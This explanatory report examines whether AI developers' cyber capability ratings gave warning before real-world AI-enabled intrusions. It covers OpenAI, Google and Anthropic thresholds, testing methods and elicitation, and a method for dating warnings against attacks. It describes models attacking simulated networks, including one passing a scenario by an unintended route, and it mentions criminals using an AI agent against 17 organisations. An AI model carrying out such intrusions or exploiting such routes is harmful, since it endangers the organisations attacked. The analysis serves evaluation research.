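# Did cyber evaluations of AI models warn before real-world AI attacks?

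## Cyber capability thresholds and the tests behind them

Cyber evaluations test how well an AI model can attack computer systems. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and some government institutes run their own. Several developers then compare the results with a level of ability they described in advance as dangerous, and publish a rating for the model. The rating can warn software maintainers and likely victims that a new model is about to make break-ins cheaper or easier, so that they can prepare before the break-ins start.

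It can be hard to judge whether cyber evaluations gave warning of an attack, even in a simple case. Suppose a developer reports in spring that its newest model is below the threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and in autumn an intruder uses one of that developer's models to break into a dozen companies. The developer may have tested badly, or the threshold may have described a much harder attack than the one the intruder carried out. The intruder may also have given the model better tools and more attempts than the testers did, or used a newer model released in the summer. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing the exact wording of the threshold and something about what the tests measure.

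### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and running an intrusion

People use "hacking ability" to mean several different things. Finding a flaw means spotting a mistake in software that could let someone do what its makers meant to prevent. Exploiting the flaw means writing a program or sequence of inputs, called an exploit, that takes advantage of the mistake. An intrusion is a whole operation against an organisation, in which the attacker studies the target, gets in, obtains higher privileges, moves from machine to machine, stays hidden and finally steals or destroys something.

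A zero-day is a software flaw that the maintainers do not know about when someone finds or exploits it. It is valuable to an attacker because no fix exists yet. Nearly every large AI developer treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major sign of danger, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which those developers belong. But an intruder may need only a deceptive email, a stolen password or an old flaw that the victim never patched.

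OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber, a model it built to find and exploit flaws and released in November 2026, show how far the abilities can diverge. Playtech.ro's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos încât l-a clasificat* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated system flagged 2,308 possible flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It reproduced 1,724 of them and produced working exploits for 948, or about 41% of those flagged. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. All the exploits were for local privilege escalation, in which a user who already has a limited account on a machine gains an administrator's rights, so none of them alone would let an attacker into a company's network.

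### The wording of the thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for extra safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer commits to those safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating end-to-end operations "against reasonably hardened targets" (those with reasonable security measures) or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model can meet the second criterion without being able to run an intrusion, but it must exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them.

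Like High, Critical can be met in two ways. A model with tools could find zero-days of every severity, and write working exploits for them, in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without a person's help. Or it could work out novel ways to attack hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, after a person has told it only the broad aim. Critical is a much higher threshold than High. An AI-run intrusion that used familiar methods against ordinary companies would fall well short of Critical, and might not demonstrate High either if the companies had weak defences.

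The harm OpenAI calls severe is also much larger than the harm most cybercrime causes. It counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In April 2025 it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. That statement covered only harm on this scale, so the models could still have been useful for breaking into companies.

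When OpenAI rates a model High, it must put safeguards against misuse in place before external release, secure the model itself, and guard against harmful behaviour by the model before large-scale internal use. For a model rated Critical, the duties begin during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported plans to revise the framework, but OpenAI was still using the High and Critical labels that November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber.

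Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) set out two for cyber. A model reached "cyber autonomy level 1" if an attacker could use it to drastically reduce the cost of end-to-end attacks on organisations with limited security, for example through full automation. It reached "cyber uplift level 1" if its help cut the cost of high-impact attacks, or the resources they needed, by a factor of ten or more.

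Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps only the uplift level and drops the factor of ten. The model must now provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", relative to a baseline without generative AI. The older autonomy level was the closest of Google's thresholds to ordinary crime. A model that automated cheap break-ins at poorly defended firms would plausibly have met it, but under the 2026 wording someone would first have to show that the added harm was severe. Comparing a rating with an event therefore requires the version in force when the developer issued the rating.

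Google sets an alert threshold below the critical capability level to flag models that may reach that level before the next assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually include safeguards, but it may include updating the alert threshold instead if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. If a model reaches the critical level, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general external release. The April 2026 version added "tracked capability levels", which cover significant harms below the severe scale. Google has set these for weapons of mass destruction and for risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not for cyber.

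Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sorts its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the technical and safety report released with the models in May 2025, puts Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and Opus 4 under ASL-3, which has stricter deployment protections and security controls and focuses particularly on biological risk. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up, for Opus 4. The threshold behind the ASL-3 decision concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required cyber tests but had no formal cyber threshold, meaning a defined level of hacking skill that would oblige the company to adopt stricter safeguards. "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" were therefore informal labels when Anthropic applied them to hacking.

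As of January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic, defined as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". The examples given are novel zero-day exploit chains, complex malware, and extensive, hard-to-detect network intrusions. The Forum took this wording from the same policy document that Anthropic had cited in May 2025, so the listing is not evidence that Anthropic adopted a binding threshold between those dates.

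Among other developers, Meta defines its threshold more concretely than most, as the automated end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network protected according to best practice. Most of the others refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help, and the Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what these words mean. It also notes that the frameworks concentrate on how AI helps low-skilled attackers and generally have no threshold for highly skilled, well-resourced groups. State hackers could therefore gain a good deal from a model in ways that no developer's threshold covers.

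### Precautionary ratings

Developers sometimes give a model a precautionary rating, treating it as over a threshold because they cannot rule out that it is. Anthropic did this when it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, and OpenAI did it in February 2026 when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but that the model had passed every test score the company used as an early indicator.

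A developer may warn that a model could have a dangerous capability before confirming that it does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It restricted the model's network and tool access, extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter controls, but did not pause all development. On 1 September, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The August announcement was a public warning 25 days earlier, but only that Astra might have the ability. Counting precautionary ratings as warnings gives earlier dates but weaker claims, and some of the models are likely to turn out less able than their ratings.

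### Capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and time horizons

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking exercise in which the model must retrieve a hidden string, the flag, from a vulnerable program or small system. The flag makes automatic grading possible. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used professional-level challenges that require at least two chained exploitation steps, and gave the model a Linux computer with common attack tools. Success is fair evidence that a model can find and exploit a flaw in a confined setting. But the designers guarantee that a flaw exists and tell the model what to retrieve, and an attacker facing real software has neither advantage. A model may also have seen published solutions to public challenges in training. The tasks leave out the planning, deception and adaptation of a full campaign.

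OpenAI supplements them with CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. It ran 34 of the 40 challenges in the benchmark's "zero-day" configuration, which gives the model no description of the flaw. The flaws are already publicly catalogued, so they are not zero-days in the usual sense. Web applications are a narrow class of target, and OpenAI considers their flaws less broadly useful to attackers than flaws in operating systems.

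In a cyber range, a model must carry out a multi-step attack across a simulated network. Of the common tests, this is the closest to a real intrusion. OpenAI's ranges did not yet include the defences and monitoring that could interrupt an attacker. They also had less clutter than a network people have used for years, which made the right path easier to find. A good result may therefore overstate what a model could do against a well-guarded bank, though probably by less for a small firm where nobody is watching the logs.

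A time horizon condenses results from many tasks into one figure: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reports cyber results in this form. Testers measure or estimate the human time for each task, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve of success against length. A common choice is the logistic curve

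p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t)),

where t is the human time and a and b come from the fit. The 50% horizon is then 2^(a/b), and the 80% horizon is 2^((a − ln 4)/b), which is always shorter. If b is 0.7, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of about half an hour. Two published horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate and similar tasks.

The time horizon is useful for tracking a trend, but human time is a poor measure of danger because a tedious task may take a person longer than a clever and damaging one. Once a model solves nearly every task in the collection, testers can no longer measure its horizon and can only report a minimum. If the collection has only self-contained exercises without defenders, a long horizon is no evidence that the model could succeed against a defended network.

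All of these tests measure the model working alone, while many thresholds concern how much it helps a person. The Frontier Model Forum describes controlled trials in which researchers measure this help by comparing people with AI assistance to people with only other tools, such as search engines.

OpenAI considers strong results on its capture-the-flag tasks, CVE-Bench and its cyber range together "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching its High threshold. It reached this view after studying past cyber incidents that caused severe harm, all of which had required advanced exploits, automation of the whole attack, and consistency. Models on either side of the threshold can have similar scores. OpenAI kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it lacked operational consistency, but it and its successor scored the same on capture-the-flag tasks, and 87% and 90% on CVE-Bench,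 the test OpenAI associates with consistency.

### Elicitation

Every score also depends on elicitation, which means the tools, prompts, attempts and computing budget that testers give a model to bring out its full ability. OpenAI commits to testing with the highest-capability settings, the best available supporting software and a model version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a refusal would otherwise look like inability. Anthropic tested several versions of each model from different points in training, including some without safety training, and reported all the scores to the people who chose the safeguards. They based their decision on the abilities of the release candidates and the trends during training.

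The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI scored its capture-the-flag tasks by "pass@12", which counts a task as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of passing. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI used "pass@1", the success rate of a single attempt, so the same model would score 20%. Pass@12 is more relevant to an attacker who can retry in private, while pass@1 is more relevant to one whom a failed attempt might expose. Developers have no shared standard for how many attempts to allow, which makes scores from different companies hard to compare.

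OpenAI describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get out of a model. Such testing can therefore show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, yet a rating below High depends largely on low scores. Inferring from low scores that a model lacks an ability is reasonable when it fails easy exercises despite good tools and many attempts. The inference is much weaker when the testers had a small budget or when better supporting software appears after release. Google acknowledges in its framework that other actors may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk.

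## How to compare the date of a warning with the date of an event

A warning is a dated public statement, based on evaluation, that AI models have a named offensive capability or will soon have it. An event is a dated real-world use of that capability, either to find a software flaw or to enter a system. To compare them, an analyst dates the warning and the event, checks that both concern the same capability, subtracts one date from the other, and classifies the result. The analyst should settle the rules for dating and matching before looking at the dates, because these choices can reverse the answer.

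*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of public signals tend to precede ordinary cyberattacks. The researchers collected 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure from 2010 to 2024 and looked for related signals, such as government alerts, security companies' research and entries in flaw databases. They did not study AI evaluations, but they faced the same problems of dating signals and matching them to attacks.

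### Dating the warning

Four kinds of statement could count as a warning: a forecast that models will reach some ability in the future, a report that a model has crossed an alert threshold, a precautionary rating, and a confirmed rating. An analyst who reports a lead time should say which kind of statement it is measured from. For Astra, counting from OpenAI's August announcement instead of its September confirmation makes any lead time 25 days longer.

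A forecast also needs a deadline, because without one it can never turn out wrong. In the early-warning system that Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart describe in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, an economic indicator crossing its threshold is a sign that a currency crisis may follow within 24 months. If a statement about AI hacking has no deadline, the analyst has to supply one and say so.

*On Warning*, an essay on the CIA's website about intelligence work, rejects the practice of searching backwards after an event for any earlier mention of it. According to the essay, a report that mentioned a possible coup months earlier has not effectively warned anyone unless the reader heard about it recently and with enough emphasis to remember it. Choosing a different statement as the warning can change the lead time a great deal. For the May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel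 pipeline, Emeksiz and colleagues found two earlier reports by security companies. One, published 270 days before the attack, described the emergence of the DarkSide ransomware group, and the other, published 16 days before, described how the group recruited and operated.

A warning should be dated from its publication. A developer may have had the test results for weeks before then, but outsiders could not act on them. If the developer publishes a rating on the day it releases the model, attackers may get access to the model at the same time as defenders get the warning. Analysts should also save a copy of each statement, since companies revise and move their pages. Emeksiz and colleagues found 51 entries whose archived copies had failed while they were preparing their data for release. They replaced 24 of the links and removed four.

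### Dating the event

An intrusion has at least three dates: when the attacker first acts in the victim's systems, when the intrusion is detected, and when it is publicly disclosed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that the median gap between first activity and detection was 14 days in 2025, but 122 days for espionage. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that about 42% of the intrusions in Mandiant's data were detected within a week, while about 39% lasted more than a month and 6% more than a year.

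Investigators often cannot recover the date of first activity. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intrusions using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that went undetected for 393 days on average, whereas organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. Some intruders also wipe the logs. The date of detection is also a flawed measure, because it depends on who noticed the intrusion. In 14% of Mandiant's cases, the organisation learned of the intrusion from the attacker, who had chosen when to reveal it.

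Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they estimate the time from infection to symptoms. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* uses the term "censoring" for knowing that an event occurred but not exactly when. The remedy for an intrusion is to record the earliest and latest days the attacker could have been active, and to calculate the time between the warning and each of those days.

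The gap between detection and disclosure depends on the victim, the investigators and sometimes the police. Later accounts can easily use the disclosure date as the date of the event. For instance, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) places a Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed it. Emeksiz and colleagues date Volt Typhoon, a campaign in which Chinese state hackers spent years establishing access to their targets, by a government advisory of 7 February 2024. That gives two reports from May 2023 a lead of 259 days. Both reports would probably have been late if the count had started from the hackers' first activity.

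Someone discovers a flaw, reports it to the maintainers, and publishes it, usually after a fix exists, and each step has its own date. If attackers found the flaw too, the day they first exploited it is another date. Attackers began exploiting a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, on 27 May 2023. Its maker published an advisory on 31 May, and the US National Vulnerability Database listed the flaw on 2 June. The advisory was four days late and the database entry six if we count from the first exploitation, but the advisory was on time if we count from the disclosure on 31 May. Emeksiz and colleagues recorded the database entry as a same-day signal by giving it the date of first exploitation, and MOVEit qualified for their collection only because of this convention. They disclose the convention, but a reader who saw only the resulting lag of zero days would think the database listed the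 flaw on the day the attacks began.

### Matching the capability

Strict matching requires the warning and the event to involve the same model, the same step of an attack and the same severity. Loose matching accepts a similar ability in any frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

The step matters because AI can take part in an intrusion without doing any of the hacking that developers test for. Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, a program that steals passwords and other credentials, which looked for AI tools already installed on the victim's machine and used them to search for configuration files. This does not count as a real-world case of a model finding and exploiting flaws. Severity matters because developers' thresholds cover different targets. According to the list compiled by Jackson and colleagues, the threshold set by G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates,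 includes attacks on unsecured targets if they could cause critical damage. An event may therefore match one developer's warning but not another's.

Emeksiz and colleagues wrote their matching rules in advance. A signal counted as a strict match if it shared a catalogued flaw, malware family, attacker or infrastructure with the attack. They also allowed looser links, such as a shared technique or geopolitical context, but labelled them separately, and they excluded signals that only concerned the same topic. Of their 161 signals, 129 were strict matches. When they dropped the other 32, the share of attacks covered by security companies' research fell from 78% to 67%, and coverage by government alerts fell sharply.

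There is a good argument for matching loosely, so that a warning about one model can count as a warning of an attack that used another. Attackers can switch models, and a developer's warning about its own model is partly a warning about what competitors will soon offer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A software maintainer who read in January that a closed model could exploit a type of flaw had reason to expect a downloadable model with similar skill by the summer.

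If a warning about any model and any hacking skill counts, almost every event in 2026 has some warning before it, so finding that a warning came first means very little. Strict matching rules discard many events for lack of detail. It is best to report both results, and to trust a lead more if it also appears under the strict rules. Two people should also apply the rules independently. Reviewers for Emeksiz and colleagues agreed on 84.5% of 251 decisions before they discussed their differences, which is respectable but leaves about 39 decisions that a single analyst could have settled either way.

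### Computing the lead

The lead is the date of the event minus the date of the warning, in days. A positive lead means that the warning came first, and a negative lead is a lag. If the warning falls between days w₁ and w₂ and the event between days e₁ and e₂, the lead lies between

e₁ − w₂ and e₂ − w₁.

Negative intervals of this kind already occur in cybersecurity. Kutscher estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw in 2025 was −7 days, meaning that attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before the fix was released.

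In an invented case, a developer raised its model's cyber rating on 15 July. It had published a precautionary statement on 20 May that it could not rule out the capability. An intruder using that model entered a company's network some time between 1 May and 10 June. The company detected the intrusion on 10 June and disclosed it on 20 August.

| Date used for the event | Lead of the 15 July rating | Lead of the 20 May statement |
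|---|---|---|
| First activity, 1 May to 10 June | −75 to −35 days | −19 to +21 days |
| Detection, 10 June | −35 days | +21 days |
| Disclosure, 20 August | +36 days | +92 days |

The developer raised the rating in July, 35 to 75 days after the first activity and 36 days before the company disclosed the intrusion in August. The company was already compromised when the rating changed, but someone following the news would naturally have concluded that the evaluation gave warning. The May statement is harder to judge because it may have come anywhere from three weeks before the intruder got in to 19 days after. The analyst should leave open which came first unless better logs turn up.

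The date of first activity is the right one for judging whether a warning could have helped the victim keep the intruder out. A later warning might still help the victim find the intruder, or help other companies that the intruder has not reached yet. Comparing the warning with the disclosure date shows only whether the public heard about the capability from an evaluation before it heard about the attack.

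### Classifying the result

The case is a lead if the whole range is positive and a lag if the whole range is negative. It is a miss, rather than only a late warning, if an evaluation before the event had judged the capability absent. If the developer in the invented case had reported in April that its model could not carry out such an intrusion, the analyst should record both a miss and the lag of the July rating.

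A rating below a threshold is not necessarily a miss, because the intrusion may have been much easier than the attacks the threshold describes. Other events involve abilities that no evaluation had tested for. These events came without warning and may point to a gap in the testing, but they are not cases where evaluators tested for an ability and wrongly concluded that the model lacked it.

Weather forecasters use "miss" more broadly. *Creating Verification Numbers Part 3*, a post by the American weather agency NOAA on checking tornado warnings, counts any tornado without a warning as a miss. It gives a late warning a negative lead and a miss no lead value, whereas the National Weather Service's method at the time recorded a miss as a lead of zero. If two warnings led by 30 and 20 days and a third event had no warning, the mean lead is 25 days under the post's rule and about 17 under the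 Weather Service's. A zero also wrongly suggests that a warning arrived on the day of the event.

Showing that a warning changed anything requires separate evidence. Emeksiz and colleagues measured only whether a source published a signal, not whether a defender saw it and acted. For an AI evaluation, the evidence would be that, because of it, the developer restricted access, maintainers sped up their fixes, or likely victims changed their defences. A short lead may leave no time for any of this. Of the 117 signals that Emeksiz and colleagues dated to the day of an attack or earlier, 27% came within seven days of the attack, and a security team that reviewed its sources weekly could have read many of them too late.

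### Errors that careful dating does not remove

Undetected attacks make warnings look early. If criminals first used a model for intrusions in March, the developer issued a warning in June, and another group's attack in September was the first to be detected, the warning would appear to come three months before the first attack when it actually came three months after. The error is nearly always in this direction, because a newly discovered attack can only move the date of the first known attack earlier.

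The problem is worst for recent months, because only the attacks that were discovered quickly are known so far. Epidemiologists call the corresponding error in their studies right truncation. If espionage intrusions in late 2026 stay hidden as long as they did in 2025, about half of those that began on 1 September will still be unknown at the end of December.

The way researchers select cases can add to the error. Emeksiz and colleagues included an attack only if they could link it to at least one signal dated on or before the day of the attack. They acknowledge that this favours attacks with a public footprint, so their finding that two kinds of source covered 93% of the attacks may not hold for attacks in general. An analyst of AI evaluations would do better to list the events first, without regard to warnings, and then search for statements about each one.

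Many events also lack a named model, which rules out strict matching. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of real-world misuse largely on security analyses by AI companies. These companies can see what people do with the models they host, but not what someone does with a downloaded model on a private machine. Strictly matched events are therefore likely to over-represent hosted models, especially those of developers that publish reports on misuse. An event without a named model can still be matched loosely if there is good evidence that AI supplied the ability in question. That evidence is often missing, and Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

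Some warnings are also based partly on the incidents they seem to predict. Suppose that in the invented case the developer detected the intrusion on 10 June, by monitoring its users, and raised the rating partly for that reason. The rating would still precede the disclosure by 36 days, but the developer would already have known about the intrusion. The analyst should then count the rating as a warning only for later events. Developers do not always say what prompted a rating, so it is worth checking whether they knew of any misuse at the time.

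### Recognising a false alarm

A warning with no event yet is undecided. It becomes a possible false alarm only after a stated period, and the length of that period is a judgement. Emeksiz and colleagues required 180 days without a public report of harm before using a serious flaw or advisory as a comparison case that had led to no known attack. That wait is reasonable for ordinary exploitation but far too short for intrusions that stay hidden for more than a year.

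Even a long period with no reported attacks after a warning has several possible explanations. The developer may have withheld the model or blocked dangerous requests, or maintainers may have fixed the flaws in time. In these cases, the absence of attacks is the result the warning was meant to produce. Attackers may also have found easier methods, or succeeded without anyone noticing.

The evidence needed to show that a warning was false depends on what the warning claimed. A forecast that criminals will use a capability within a year is wrong if no such use comes to light in that time, provided that attackers had access to suitable models and detection was reasonably good. A confirmed rating claims only that the model has the ability, so a lack of attacks cannot refute it. Better tests could refute it, for example by showing that the model succeeded only because the testers gave it hints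 or because it had seen the solutions. A precautionary rating claims only that the developer could not rule out the ability. If later tests find that the model was under the threshold, that claim was still true when the developer made it.

A developer that rated every model as dangerous would never miss an event, but defenders would soon stop listening to its warnings. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Kaminsky and colleagues set the thresholds for their economic indicators to balance false signals against missed crises. They could do this because they had many past crises to learn from.

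### Why a handful of cases gives no hit rate

With few cases, the share of events that had a warning beforehand is almost worthless as an estimate of the true rate. If three of four events followed a warning, the observed rate is 75%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%, even if the four cases are independent and a fair sample of all events. Perfect results also leave wide uncertainty. Emeksiz and colleagues classed six source types as precursors of attacks, and none of the six gave a signal in any of the 12 comparison cases. With zero out of 12, the true rate of false signals could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%, at 95% confidence.

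Cases are rarely independent. One criminal described by Jackson and colleagues used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in a month. Counting these as 17 events would let a single warning, or a single failure to warn, dominate the total. Emeksiz and colleagues had the same problem when several sources reported on one attack. The p-value for the difference between their types of source was 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ when they counted every source separately, and 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ in a related test that counted each attack once. The second value is about 5,000 times larger, though it is still strong evidence of a difference.

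Calculating a hit rate also requires a complete list of events, and none exists. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes knowledge of past cyber operations as scattered across incident reports, academic case studies and commercial intelligence, and presented too inconsistently to compare systematically. It proposes a standard dataset that would record the capabilities used, the target's defences and the outcome. Until someone builds one, researchers can compare only the cases that victims, investigators and AI companies chose to publish.

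## When developers raised their cyber ratings

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported during 2025 that their models were getting better at hacking, but they reported it in different ways. OpenAI compared each new model with its High threshold and rated every one below it until February 2026. Google announced in spring 2025 that a model had crossed an alert threshold, but in February 2026 it still rated its newest model below the critical capability level. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold in 2025 and described its models' progress in general terms.

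### OpenAI's ratings in 2025

OpenAI introduced its cyber range in April 2025 with o3, which it rated below High. In August, it expanded the range from two scenarios to five for GPT-5, which it also rated below High. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model released in November, scored 76%.

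The newer model did better largely because it could work for longer. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and the long logs from hacking tools soon fill it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can condense its earlier work and continue in a fresh window, a technique called compaction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes tests in which the model could use up to ten windows. The model passed six of the eight range scenarios it attempted, including all four that GPT-5 had failed.

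OpenAI still rated the model below High because neither its capture-the-flag score nor its CVE-Bench score reached the level OpenAI treats as a sign of possible High ability. But OpenAI said it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

Irregular, an AI security company that OpenAI had hired to test the model, saw no such progress. On Irregular's own challenges, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about as good as GPT-5 or slightly worse. Both models solved 17 of 18 easy challenges. GPT-5 solved 11 of 17 medium challenges and one of six hard ones, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved nine medium challenges and no hard ones. Irregular concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.

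Elicitation is a plausible reason the two sets of tests gave different results. Irregular had the tools for compaction but too little time to experiment with them, so it may have tested the new model without its main advantage. This doesn't show how well the model would have done on Irregular's challenges with better tools. The difference in results does show that an outside evaluator can miss a large improvement, or that a developer's own test can exaggerate one.

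In November 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating. It also recommended harder cyber tests, faster investment in safeguards, and more care to ensure that outside testers could bring out a model's full ability. Finally, it recommended exploring whether OpenAI should look for cyber harm beyond the two routes in its framework, which are automated operations and automated exploitation of flaws. The group was therefore already considering whether a model might be dangerous in a way that the High threshold did not cover.

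OpenAI gave its forecast more prominence on 10 December 2025, when it published a report warning that upcoming models were likely to reach High. It said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level, but Axios noted that it did not say when the first would. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the company issued the warning mainly because the models could work for long periods, which allows brute-force attacks. He said defenders would catch such attacks "pretty easily".

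OpenAI first published this forecast on 18 November, in a sentence of a technical document about a programming tool. The version published 22 days later, on 10 December, was a public announcement that a software maintainer or a company's security team might plausibly have read. The December date is therefore better for judging the forecast as a warning meant to make people prepare.

On 18 December, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and rated it below High too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) repeats the forecast and reports the company's best capture-the-flag result so far. The cyber range now had 11 scenarios, and the new model passed eight, one fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It solved one of the eight, Leaked Token, by a route the designers had not intended. OpenAI judged that the model lacked the consistency needed for High, and wrote that "a consistent pattern of mistakes,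 even occasional ones" was incompatible with attacks at scale.

### The February 2026 decision

Seven weeks later, on 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. OpenAI used capture-the-flag tasks to test for advanced exploits, the cyber range to test for automation of a whole attack, and CVE-Bench to test for consistency. Each test had a pass mark, but OpenAI doesn't give the figures in the system card. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

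OpenAI regarded passing the evaluations as necessary but not sufficient for High cyber capability. GPT-5.3-Codex passed, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model had this capability, but the results did not show that it did.

The scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and two earlier models, both of which OpenAI had kept below High, were as follows.

| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
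|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, single attempt | – | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range, scenarios passed | 7 of 11 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular: network attack simulation | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evasion | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| Irregular: CyScenarioBench | – | None solved | None solved |

The professional capture-the-flag tasks cannot explain why the rating changed, because GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on them. If the pass mark stayed the same, GPT-5.2-Codex had already met it in December.

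CVE-Bench was the test on which OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short, and the newer model scored only slightly higher, at 90% compared with 87%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the difference represents about three more successes in 102 attempts. If the attempts are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so chance could easily account for all of it. OpenAI calls the two models' performance comparable.

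If OpenAI kept the same pass mark from December to February, it must have been above 87% and no higher than 90%. It is hard to see why a model that fails 13% of the time is too unreliable for attacks at scale while one that fails 10% of the time may be reliable enough. OpenAI's own experts also consider the flaws in the test relatively straightforward. The change of rating is therefore poor evidence of a change in consistency. This is not a reason to do without a pass mark, since any pass mark will separate some models with nearly equal scores.

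The cyber range offers better evidence of progress. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. Four of the scenarios were new, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of these while the earlier programming models passed none. On the 11 older scenarios, it passed ten, two more than GPT-5.2-Codex but only one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the November model.

OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, so an unreliable model can pass, as it can under pass@12. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 4% of the time has about an even chance of passing, and one that succeeds 10% of the time has about an 81% chance. Failing all 16 attempts is also weak evidence of inability, because at 95% confidence the success rate could still be as high as 17%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed the Financial Capital and HTTPS Oracle scenarios, GPT-5.2-Codex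 failed both, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed both. The models may have differed in ability, but chance could produce the same pattern.

This scoring is reasonable for testing whether a model can complete an attack at all. It is a poor measure of consistency, because a model gets the same result for one success as for 16.

OpenAI's account of individual attempts is more informative than the number of passes. In the Binary Exploitation scenario, the model had to notice that an internal server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned, and exploit it to run commands on the server. Earlier models succeeded only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without this help. In Firewall Evasion, GPT-5.3-Codex found and exploited a flaw by probing a network service, although the designers had expected it to need a web search. It was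 also the first model OpenAI saw reliably control a compromised machine through an unstable connection.

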